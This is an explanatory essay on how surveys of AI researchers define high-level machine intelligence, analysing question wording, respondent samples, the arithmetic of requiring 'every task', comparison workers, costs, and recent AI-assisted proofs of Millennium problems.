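# Defining high-level machine intelligence in surveys of AI timelines

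## The definition and the surveys that use it

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the hypothetical point at which machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The term is best known from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series of surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led since 2016. Grace and various co-authors ask researchers who have recently published in leading AI venues, among other things, when they expect HLMI to become possible. In the latest survey with published results, from October 2023, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

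That date depends unusually heavily on the wording of the question. Researchers in the same survey gave a date of 2116 when asked about all occupations instead of all tasks. Anyone using the forecast needs to know which wording the respondents saw.

### What respondents read

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reproduces the definition as it appeared in the questionnaire. Under this definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are then instructed to ignore aspects of tasks "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

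Five parts of this wording do the work:

- "Unaided machines" rules out a person and a machine working together. A lawyer who drafts twice as fast with an AI assistant is no evidence of HLMI, because the machine has to manage the work alone.
- "Every task" sets the breadth. On a literal reading, a single task that machines cannot do is enough to hold the milestone off. The questionnaire has no definition of a task.
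- "Better and more cheaply than human workers" sets a bar for quality and another for cost, and the machine must clear both. A system that outperforms an accountant at ten times the accountant's salary falls short. Which human workers it has to beat is left open.
- The human-advantage exclusion takes out whatever a person can do only by virtue of being a person. A court might refuse a machine juror however well it weighed the evidence, and without the exclusion that refusal alone could put HLMI out of reach for good.
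- "Feasibility, not adoption" separates what machines could do from what anyone uses them for. HLMI could therefore arrive while most people still have their jobs.

Separately from the definition, Grace and her co-authors ask respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A respondent who thinks a large war might stop AI research in the 2030s has to ignore that possibility. The 2047 forecast is therefore conditional on science continuing, and anyone who wanted an unconditional forecast would have to account for the chance of disruption.

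### Why the milestone needs a definition

AI researchers talk about "human-level AI" and "general AI", but neither phrase has a settled meaning. Two respondents who agreed completely about the next fifty years could name dates decades apart because they had different machines in mind, and nobody reading the results could tell. A written definition gives respondents the same text to interpret, but they may still interpret it differently. This is presumably why the ESPAI team had test respondents talk aloud about what they thought the questions meant while taking the survey, as Grace describes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

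Consistent wording also matters when a survey is repeated, because otherwise a change in the forecast dates may reflect only the new wording. For this reason, AI Impacts kept almost all of its 2023 questions identical to those of both 2016 and 2022 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

HLMI is also the starting point for other survey questions. In 2022, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then estimate the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. AI Impacts reports a median answer of 20% for within two years of HLMI and 80% for within thirty. Any vagueness in the definition carries over into these answers, because the years are counted from HLMI's arrival.

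### An older and weaker meaning

Müller and Bostrom had already used the term "high-level machine intelligence" in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Under their definition, a machine had to perform at least as well as a typical human in most professions. Grace and her co-authors reviewed all the earlier surveys of AI experts when they prepared the 2016 survey, and built on that definition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) explains that they wanted to capture what people commonly mean by human-level or general AI, in contrast to AI that does one narrow thing.

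The ESPAI's definition is much harder to meet than the one from 2012/13. It requires machines to do "every" task rather than "most" professions, and to do the work better than humans rather than at least as well. It compares machines with "human workers", without specifying which ones, rather than with a "typical" human. It also adds a cost requirement. Grace and colleagues' only comment on the cost-based version is that AI would have profound social consequences if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively than people. They also point out that, other things being equal, the less demanding notions of HLMI in earlier surveys should produce earlier dates. Dates from the 2012/13 survey and the ESPAI therefore refer to different milestones, although both surveys use the term "high-level machine intelligence".

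Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in 2019 that changed the definition of HLMI and many of the questions, so AI Impacts regards much of their data as not directly comparable with its own. The 2017 paper prints only the first sentence of the definition, omitting the human-advantage exclusion and the instruction on feasibility. Given how little the questionnaire changed between 2016 and 2022, the 2016 respondents very probably read both.

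### Who answered

The population for the 2016 survey by Grace and her co-authors was everyone who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML in 2015, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) responded. AI Impacts reran the survey between June and August 2022 with authors from the same two conferences. It sent about 4,271 invitations and received 738 responses (17%), some of them partial.

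The 2023 survey was much larger. The team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), which made six venues, and wrote to every researcher from those venues whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. Between 5 and 24 October 2023, 2,778 of them (15%) responded. To keep the questionnaire short, the team puts most questions only to a random part of the sample, so the 2023 dates for HLMI are based on answers from 1,714 people.

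With a response rate of 15%, the people who answered may think differently from those who didn't. To try to limit this, the team described the topic vaguely in the 2023 invitation, as "the future of AI progress", and paid respondents $50. After the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied, and found only small differences in citation count, seniority, gender and country of origin.

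The gaps were larger in the 2023 comparison. Women took part at about 66% of the base rate, and people with Asian undergraduate degrees at about 84%, according to AI Impacts. The second gap matters more for HLMI because researchers with Asian undergraduate degrees expect it sooner, by 11 years in the 2023 survey. In 2016 their aggregate forecast was 30 years, against 74 for those with North American undergraduate degrees. With differences that large, the geographical mix of a sample can shift the headline date. Grace concludes that a perfectly representative survey would have found somewhat earlier dates. That seems right, but demographic checks cannot settle whether people with strong views about AI timelines are more inclined to answer, although the vague invitation makes such self-selection harder.

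In a separate 2017 survey, Toby Walsh asked a broader group of AI and robotics experts an almost identical HLMI question. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the roboticists. Grace and colleagues compare these dates with a figure of 2057 for the machine-learning researchers they surveyed, so the answer did not depend much at the time on the respondents' technical field.

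None of these samples consists of experts in the whole question. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. The definition makes this a bigger problem than it would be for a purely technical milestone. "Every task" includes wiring a house and removing an appendix, and "more cheaply" depends on wages and running costs, which researchers who publish at NeurIPS do not necessarily know much about.

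### How a respondent answers

Each respondent in these surveys gives three pairs of year and probability for HLMI. Half get fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half get fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give the probability that HLMI will have arrived by then. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves to produce an aggregate forecast of HLMI's probability over time.

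The phrase "a 50% chance by 2047" describes that averaged curve. It doesn't mean that half the researchers expect HLMI before 2047 and half after.

### The dates

The three published surveys had the following results. The 10% date for the 2016 survey is the survey year plus the reported nine years.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
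| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 |

Some older publications give 2059 for the 2022 survey, which is the figure AI Impacts first reported. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) attribute the later change to small alterations in their code and better data cleaning.

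The 50% date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shrank roughly as time passed, from 45 years to about 37. In the next survey, little more than a year later, the date was thirteen years earlier. ChatGPT launched between these two surveys, and there was a burst of public argument about AI risk. The survey data cannot show whether these events caused the change.

Chance and the wider invitation list are both unlikely to explain the thirteen-year difference. Among respondents who received the fixed-probabilities question, Grace and colleagues found the difference highly significant (p = .0001). Four of the six venues were new in 2023, but respondents from those venues held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML.

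The 10% dates moved differently from the 50% dates. They went from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2029 in the 2022 survey, then came forward to 2027 in the 2023 survey. A summary that gives only the 50% year hides both this difference and the disagreement among respondents, whose individual answers range very widely in every survey. The 2023 aggregate has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, which makes the average more precise, and not to any convergence of views.

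The respondents seem only partly aware of this. The survey asked some of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. 44% answered "Not much", 46% "A moderate amount" and 10% "A lot", according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues.

### The 2024 survey

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. On 31 October 2025, she promised the results "soon" in the FAQ on methods. That FAQ was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in mid-April 2026, and no HLMI figures from the 2024 survey had appeared by early December 2026.

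Little else about the 2024 survey is public. Invitations went to tens of thousands of people, and those who declined could follow a link to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from research of this kind. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that some people decline because of their opinions. AI Impacts describes the questions as almost identical every year, apart from minor edits and additions, and mentions no change to the definition of HLMI. If that holds for 2024, the survey's forecast dates for HLMI will be comparable with the earlier ones.

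For now, 2047 is still the figure in use, though the survey answers behind it are more than three years old. It appears, for example, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of forecasts about artificial general intelligence, a loose name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most work.

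## How much "every task" demands

HLMI arrives only when machines meet its standard on every task, so its date is set by the task that takes them longest. If that task is tuning church organs, progress on ordinary work brings HLMI closer only if it also helps machines tune organs.

### The arithmetic of the last task

Number the tasks from 1 to n, and write Tᵢ for the year in which machines first meet HLMI's standard on task i. HLMI then arrives in the year

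T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

For HLMI to exist by year t, machines must have mastered all n tasks by then. Its probability therefore cannot exceed that of the least likely task:

P(T ≤ t) ≤ min P(Tᵢ ≤ t)

This limit holds however the tasks are related. A respondent who gives machines a 30% chance of being able to wire a house by 2040 cannot consistently give HLMI more than a 30% chance by 2040. Likewise, the year in which HLMI reaches a 50% chance cannot be earlier than the year in which any single task it covers reaches 50%.

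How far the probability of HLMI falls below the limit depends on how the tasks are correlated. If they are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the probability of success at another, the probability of HLMI is the product of the individual probabilities. For 100 tasks, each 99% likely to be achieved by a given year, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If all the tasks depend on the same advance, so that they all succeed or all fail, the probability is 99%. If exactly one of the hundred is certain to fail, and each is equally likely to be that one, the probability is zero.

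The number of tasks matters a great deal under independence and not at all if everything falls together:

| Tasks, each 99% likely | Chance of all, if independent | Chance of all, if they stand or fall together | Chance each task needs for a 50% chance of all, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% | 99.93% |

Progress on one task carries over to some tasks more than others. A model that gets better at drafting leases will probably get better at drafting wills too, since the same training improves both, but it may be no closer to fixing a boiler. A respondent's HLMI date therefore depends partly on how far they expect one advance to carry over to the rest of human work, which the questionnaire doesn't cover. Two respondents who agree on the date for each task could still give HLMI dates decades apart if they differ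 on this.

### What the questionnaire leaves open

The arithmetic depends on a list of tasks, which respondents aren't given, so they have to decide how finely to divide work. If "preparing tax returns" is one task, a machine that excels at ordinary returns can make up for a few bad ones. But if each type of return is a separate task, failing at returns for farmers with income in three countries could be enough to delay HLMI. Dividing the same work more finely makes the milestone stricter.

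It is also unclear which activities count as tasks. "Human workers" suggests paid work, but some respondents may include unpaid activities, such as cooking dinner or looking after one's own parents. It is even less clear whether to count new kinds of work. If people who lose their jobs to machines find other things to do, such as supervising the machines, "every task" might include tasks that nobody had thought of in 2023. Machines would then have to master new tasks as they appeared, rather than only those that existed at the date of the survey.

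The survey's example tasks include folding laundry and wiring a house, so "every task" is clearly meant to include physical work. From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suspect that some people think of physical manipulation when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Little in the questionnaire would have corrected this reading. Only four of the 39 example tasks in the 2023 survey require physical work, and each respondent saw four of the 39. If the draw was random, almost two thirds of respondents saw no physical task.

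If a definition requires machines to do every task, failing at a task that only a few dozen people perform is as disqualifying as failing at driving or bookkeeping. Someone interested in the economy would probably weight tasks by the hours or wages that go into them, so organ tuning would count for very little. A threshold such as 90% of tasks would also prevent any single task from being decisive, but it would still require a list of tasks.

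### A list that can be counted

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, is the nearest thing to such a list. It breaks jobs into thousands of written task descriptions and groups the jobs into families such as management or legal work. A definition that relies on O*NET counts only the tasks listed there, so it excludes housework in one's own home and any new kind of work until someone writes an entry for it.

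Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested language models on a large share of the tasks in O*NET. The MIT team had GPT-4 pick out tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. From those, the team took 6,648 that consist at least partly of text and wrote up to two concrete examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with experience of the job then rated the results from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would receive them. A 7 meant that the work was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

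Across all models and tasks, 60% of attempts scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The last figure is the most relevant because HLMI requires machines to do "better" than human workers. It understates what the best systems can do, because the pool includes small and old models, and the newest date from the third quarter of 2025. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate at the lowest standard, a score of at least 7, rose from 60% to 70% in little more than a year. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% by 2030 at the lowest standard and 78–91% at the highest, depending on how long the task takes. They consider this a fast scenario because progress may slow.

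Even a 97% success rate, averaged over attempts, would leave open whether machines can do every task on the list. Models might fail 3% of the time on every task, which may well be better than people manage. They might equally fail every time at about 200 of the 6,648 tasks and never at the others, in which case HLMI would not be reached until machines could do those 200 too. Mertens and colleagues find that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so at that rate each further tenfold cut would take another seven to nine years.

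The study gives better evidence on whether AI becomes able to do different tasks at about the same time. Its title contrasts two ways automation could proceed. In a "crashing wave", models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at one group of tasks, then at the next. In a "rising tide", they improve at nearly everything at once. The data fit a rising tide. Newer models beat older ones by roughly the same margin on short tasks as on long ones, and success rates are only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. Models also succeed fairly often in every field, from 49.8% of the time in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair.

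For text-based work, then, independence looks like the wrong assumption, and the true probability should be closer to the upper limit than to the product. It is unclear how far this extends to the rest of human work, because the study excludes purely physical tasks and those GPT-4 judged a language model unlikely to help with. The 69% for repair, for example, covers only the written side of the job. The last task machines learn to do is quite likely to be among those the study excludes.

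### What the last few per cent add

An older survey measured how much requiring "every" task changes forecasts by asking the same people about different shares of human work. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, approached people at random at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They defined human tasks as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". This definition settles several points that HLMI leaves open. "Paid" excludes housework, "currently" excludes work that doesn't exist yet, and "unique" implies that a task counts once however many people do it.

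Respondents then forecast when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of these tasks at least as well as a typical human. For 90% and 99%, they answered once for many systems working collectively and once for a single, broadly capable system.

| Share of paid tasks | Median years to a 50% chance, many systems | Median years to a 50% chance, one system | Respondents who said "never" for many systems |
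|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | not asked | 5 |
| 90% | 25 | 32.5 | 6 |
| 99% | 50 | 50 | 15 |

The median forecast was 25 years for AI to be able to do 90% of paid tasks and 50 years for 99%. The true gap may be a little wider, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues calculated the medians without the "never" answers (which included any date more than 5,000 years away), and these were most common for 99%. On the other hand, the questions came in ascending order on successive pages, so a respondent who had just written 25 years for 90% may have felt that 99% called for a much larger number. The percentages are also rough guesses, because respondents had no list of tasks to count from. Their median estimate of the share of paid tasks AI could already do in 2018 was 21.5%.

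Nobody in this survey forecast when machines could do 100% of tasks. But machines that can do every task can also do 99% of them, so a consistent date for "every" should be no earlier than the 99% forecast of 50 years from 2018, or 2068. The survey's standard is also easier to meet than HLMI's, since machines only have to match a typical human, regardless of cost. Yet the ESPAI's respondents gave earlier dates for HLMI, 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey.

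The two surveys asked different people and combined their answers differently, so a gap of seven or eight years proves little. But the difference in samples probably doesn't explain the gap. About a quarter of the 2018 respondents came from a conference on human-level AI and gave earlier dates than the rest, so a sample more like the ESPAI's would have made the gap larger. A likelier reason is that few people take "every" literally in a definition. They may picture a machine that is good at work in general and give the date for that. A question about 99% apparently draws more attention to the difficult remaining tasks than a question about "every task".

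### Thirty-nine tasks against all of them

The ESPAI also asks about single tasks, which allows a more direct check. The 2023 survey described 39 tasks and collected about 250 estimates for each. A task counted as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab would choose to. Grace and colleagues report that 33 of the 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. These included folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee, building a payment website from scratch, and writing a song that experienced listeners would take for a new one by Taylor Swift.

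That is weaker evidence that HLMI is close than it may seem, for two reasons. First, the list leans towards games, language and other standard problems of AI research. It is not a sample of human work, and it keeps every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not machines could already do it. Second, if 33 tasks each have a 50% chance of being done by 2033, the chance that machines can do all 33 by then is at most 50%, and if the tasks were independent it would be less than one in a billion.

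The preprint of the survey gives the number of years for the six late tasks. Counted from 2023, they compare with HLMI as follows:

| Milestone | Years to a 50% chance | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Run a machine learning study and write a paper on it | 19 | 2042 |
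| Routinely find and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
| **HLMI (every task)** | **24** | **2047** |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |

Human workers prove publishable theorems, so HLMI includes that task and should not arrive before it. The forecasts are consistent with this, but the dates are only two years apart. Respondents gave machines an even chance of proving such theorems by 2045 and an even chance of doing every task by 2047. Suppose they would have given house wiring a 60% chance by 2045. If wiring and theorems were independent, the chance of both by then would be 30%, and adding more independent tasks would lower it further. To get close to 50% for all tasks by 2047, respondents must believe that the late tasks will arrive almost together, or else they are not thinking about all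 tasks.

The way the forecasts have moved makes it hard to believe that many respondents arrived at their HLMI date by thinking through tasks one at a time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts for the 32 tasks that appeared in both moved earlier by one year on average, while the HLMI forecast moved earlier by thirteen. Since 2016, forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare have moved later, yet the HLMI forecast has moved earlier, from 2061 to 2047. These shifts are not strictly inconsistent, because only the latest tasks constrain HLMI, and four of the six late ones were new in 2023.

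### Must HLMI solve what no human has solved?

The last row of the table seems contradictory. Respondents expected machines to do every task by 2047, but one particular task only by 2050. By the limit set out above, that is impossible if HLMI covers that task.

Whether HLMI requires machines to solve the Millennium Prize Problems depends on the comparison with human workers. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one when the survey ran. HLMI requires machines to do better than people. A machine could have a greater chance than any mathematician of resolving the Riemann hypothesis, per year or per dollar, and still fail for decades. On this reading, it is sensible for the date for HLMI to come before the date for solving the problems, because machines could overtake mathematicians some years before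 stronger and cheaper mathematics leads to a solution.

Solving a Millennium problem is a task, but "every task" need not include it, because the words "than human workers" make sense only if there is some human performance to beat. If the definition covered every imaginable task, including ones that may be impossible, HLMI might never arrive. The two forecasts can therefore both be right. A three-year difference would be weak evidence of a contradiction anyway, since it compares 1,714 answers on HLMI with about 250 on the mathematical problem, mostly from different people.

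### The Riemann hypothesis and the 27-year forecast

This forecast was out of date within three years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the Millennium problems. Alpöge found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model, according to a statement quoted by Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

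The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Number theorists had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof, two of which have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

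It is less clear whether this fulfils the survey's description. Respondents had to imagine that an AI receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems and solves one "without more input from humans". Alpöge supplied a great deal of input. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a description of the work as months of repeated, expert-guided exchanges with Claude. Alpöge describes steering the search and receiving a crucial suggestion from Claude late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The word "unaided" in the definition of HLMI would also rule out such help.

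A proof from two months earlier fits the description better. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to another Millennium problem, which asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down. An internal AI system had shown that they can, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) included a Lean version of the proof. OpenAI had set its model to work on all six remaining problems, which is very close to giving it the survey's list. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that as many as 10,000 copies worked for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars in computing. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any".

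Even this case leaves some room for doubt. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but "under their direction", referring to OpenAI's mathematicians, and a strict judge would want to know how much direction they gave during those 88 hours. The training data is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on related problems with Alpöge, partly using OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. However, the survey's wording excludes only input given after the machine has received the list, so it does not exclude what a model learned in training.

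The survey counts a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it in less than a year. If the Navier–Stokes proof counts, OpenAI completed the task in September 2026, so it was feasible by September 2025 at the latest, about two years after respondents estimated that it would take 27 years. They forecast a spread of dates, which an early result doesn't by itself prove wrong, but this is still a very large miss for the task they expected last of all 39.

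Part of the explanation may be that "solve one" is met when the first problem on a list is solved, whereas HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last of the tasks. If a system has an independent 10% chance of solving each of six problems, it has a 47% chance of solving at least one and a one-in-a-million chance of solving all six. Respondents who thought about how hard a typical Millennium problem is, rather than how soon the most tractable one might be solved, would have given dates that were too late.

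The forecast for publishable theorems, 22 years, also looks far too long. Torres mentions 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of them obtained from a single prompt. This largely meets the survey's requirement that the machine work "routinely and autonomously". But the survey also requires the machine to come up with the theorems itself, and solving problems that mathematicians had already posed does not show that it can.

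The early proofs do not bring HLMI closer by the same number of years. Completing a task early brings HLMI forward only if that task was holding it up, and on the most natural reading of the definition, a Millennium problem never was. The proofs do cast doubt on the respondents' sense of which tasks will come late. They expected a machine to wire a house ten years before it solved one of these problems, but a machine that has solved the Navier–Stokes problem may still be unable to pull a cable through a wall. If respondents could be so wrong about the timing of a clearly described task, they are unlikely to know which of many thousands of undescribed tasks will be the last.

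## Better and cheaper than which workers, and at what cost

Researchers could disagree for years about whether machines had met HLMI's standard, even for a single, clearly described task. The definition requires "unaided machines" to do the task "better and more cheaply" than "human workers", but it doesn't spell out which workers a machine has to beat, what help each side may have or which costs to count.

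### The comparison worker

"Better than human workers" can be read loosely as better than a typical worker, or strictly as better than all of them. Other surveys have specified a worker for comparison. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used "the median human paid to do that task", while the panel survey in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance.

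Researchers who test AI systems also disagree about which people to compare them with. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, has at least two experts attempt each task and counts only the best attempt. The choice affects the result, because a system could easily outperform a representative sample of adults but do worse than the experts.

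Forecasting world events shows how the choice of comparison workers affects the date, because people and machines answer the same questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with the public and with "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate track records. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that several models had overtaken the median public forecast, which had beaten every model a year earlier. Superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score (a measure of error) of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

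The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a separate contest. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every bot when ranked individually.

| The machine has to beat | Result |
|---|---|
| The median forecast of the public | Passed between autumn 2024 and October 2025 |
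| The median forecast of superforecasters | Roughly level by July 2026 |
| A team of ten professionals | Statistical tie in summer 2026 |
| The best individual professional | Not passed in the summer 2026 contest |

These results are less clear-cut than they look in the table. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate their performance. A group's median forecast also tends to be more accurate than a typical member's, so machines probably overtook the typical superforecaster earlier than the table implies. And the winner among ten professionals over one season won partly by luck. For the same reason, a "best worker" standard in any occupation gets harder to meet when more people take part, even if they are no more skilled.

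The choice of worker moves the date by a year or two in forecasting, but it moved the date by decades in chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first program at a beginner's level in 1957, on admittedly weak evidence, and the first program with a higher rating than any human player in 2006. The date for "better than the best player" could also be 1997, when Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov, then world champion, although one match does not show which player is stronger overall.

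The choice of comparison worker also affects the cost test. A machine that reviews a contract for $100 is cheaper than a top lawyer but perhaps not an ordinary one, so comparing it with better workers usually makes the quality test harder and the cost test easier. If "human workers" means all of them, the machine must be better than the best lawyer and cheaper than the cheapest, a standard no human lawyer meets.

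### Workers who use AI

"Unaided" applies to the machines. Nothing in the definition prevents the human workers from using AI, and by 2026 many of them did.

If workers may use the machine they are compared with, they can give it the task and submit its output. The machine then can never be "better" than they are, unless people tend to spoil its work. Under this reading, machines could do every task perfectly and still not qualify as HLMI. The alternative is to compare machines with people who work without AI, but such people are becoming hard to find.

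METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. In its first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second study, which began that August, METR recruited 57 developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed to the refusals.

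Even without AI tools, today's workers would differ in skill from those of ten years ago. Chess players study with programs, and AI Impacts suspects that the highest human rating on record would be lower if chess programs had never existed. In other jobs, people who rely on AI may get out of practice.

Test designers have found partial solutions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI systems the same tools. *TasteVal* gives its human experts an AI model that writes their code, but bars them from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This isolates the ability being tested. An employer, however, compares the machine alone with a person using the best available tools. The person is worth hiring if what they add is worth more than their pay. This comparison is probably the most useful reading of HLMI for anyone interested in jobs, but it replaces "better"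 with "good enough that a person isn't worth adding".

### One machine or many

Because "machines" is plural, a collection of specialised systems can satisfy the definition. One system might draft contracts and another drive lorries, with neither able to do the other's job. Zhang and colleagues made this reading explicit by asking when machines would "collectively" be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked its panel about a single AI system.

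The choice determines whether HLMI describes a general intelligence. Grace and colleagues meant to capture "general AI", but a large enough collection of narrow machines would also fit their wording. Such a collection could in principle take over all existing work even if none of the machines could learn an unfamiliar job. AI Impacts (2014) makes the similar point that a machine can be as valuable as a person without having agency or superior cognitive abilities. For example, a company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker.

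The difference between one machine and many shrinks if "every task" includes building new machines, which people now do for a living. A collection of systems that covers every task could then design whatever systems it lacks, so the collection could learn new work even if no single system in it could. The forecasts that Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected in 2018 fit this argument. The median forecast for when machines could do 90% of paid tasks was later for one system than for many, but for 99% of tasks it was 50 years in both cases. The match at 99% may just reflect respondents' preference for round numbers.

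If a single system has to master every task, "human-level" is a misleading name for it. Its abilities will develop unevenly, so by the time its weakest skill matches a person's, it will be far ahead in most others. AI Impacts expects the first human-level system to be superhuman in practice.

### What counts as the machine's cost

The cost condition can be written for each task as

Cₘ < Cₕ, with Qₘ ≥ Qₕ

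where Cₘ and Cₕ are what the machine and the worker cost per task, and Qₘ and Qₕ are the quality of their work. Taken literally, "better" would require Qₘ > Qₕ, which would exclude a machine that does identical work for a tenth of the price.

Suppose a worker costs $40 for a task. If a definition requires a machine to be cheaper than the worker, one that does the task equally well for $30 meets the cost condition, and one that needs $180 doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows up to five times the human cost, which is $200 here, so the $180 machine would meet its cost condition.

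The $30 also depends on what the accountant includes. With invented but reasonable figures, the machine's advantage could disappear as follows:

| Cost included | Per task | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Running the system | $30 | $30 |
| Nine minutes of checking by a worker on $40 an hour | $6 | $36 |
| Extra errors: one more job in 20 goes wrong, at $100 each | $5 | $41 |
| Training: $10 million spread over 2 million tasks | $5 | $46 |

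Two of these costs overlap with other parts of the definition. A machine that needs checking is arguably not "unaided", so it would fail the definition regardless of cost. Errors could count against quality instead of cost, but counting them against both would penalise the machine twice.

The training and equipment cost per task depends on how often the task comes up. If developing a robot to tune church organs costs $1 million and the robot does 25,000 tunings in its lifetime, development adds $40 to each tuning, however little electricity the robot uses. A general system's training cost is spread over millions of different jobs, whereas a specialised machine's development cost is spread only over its own task. The cost condition therefore favours general systems for rare tasks, and since HLMI covers every task, the condition makes a collection of narrow machines a less likely route to HLMI.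 But if respondents count only running costs, as the five-times rule does, this effect disappears for software.

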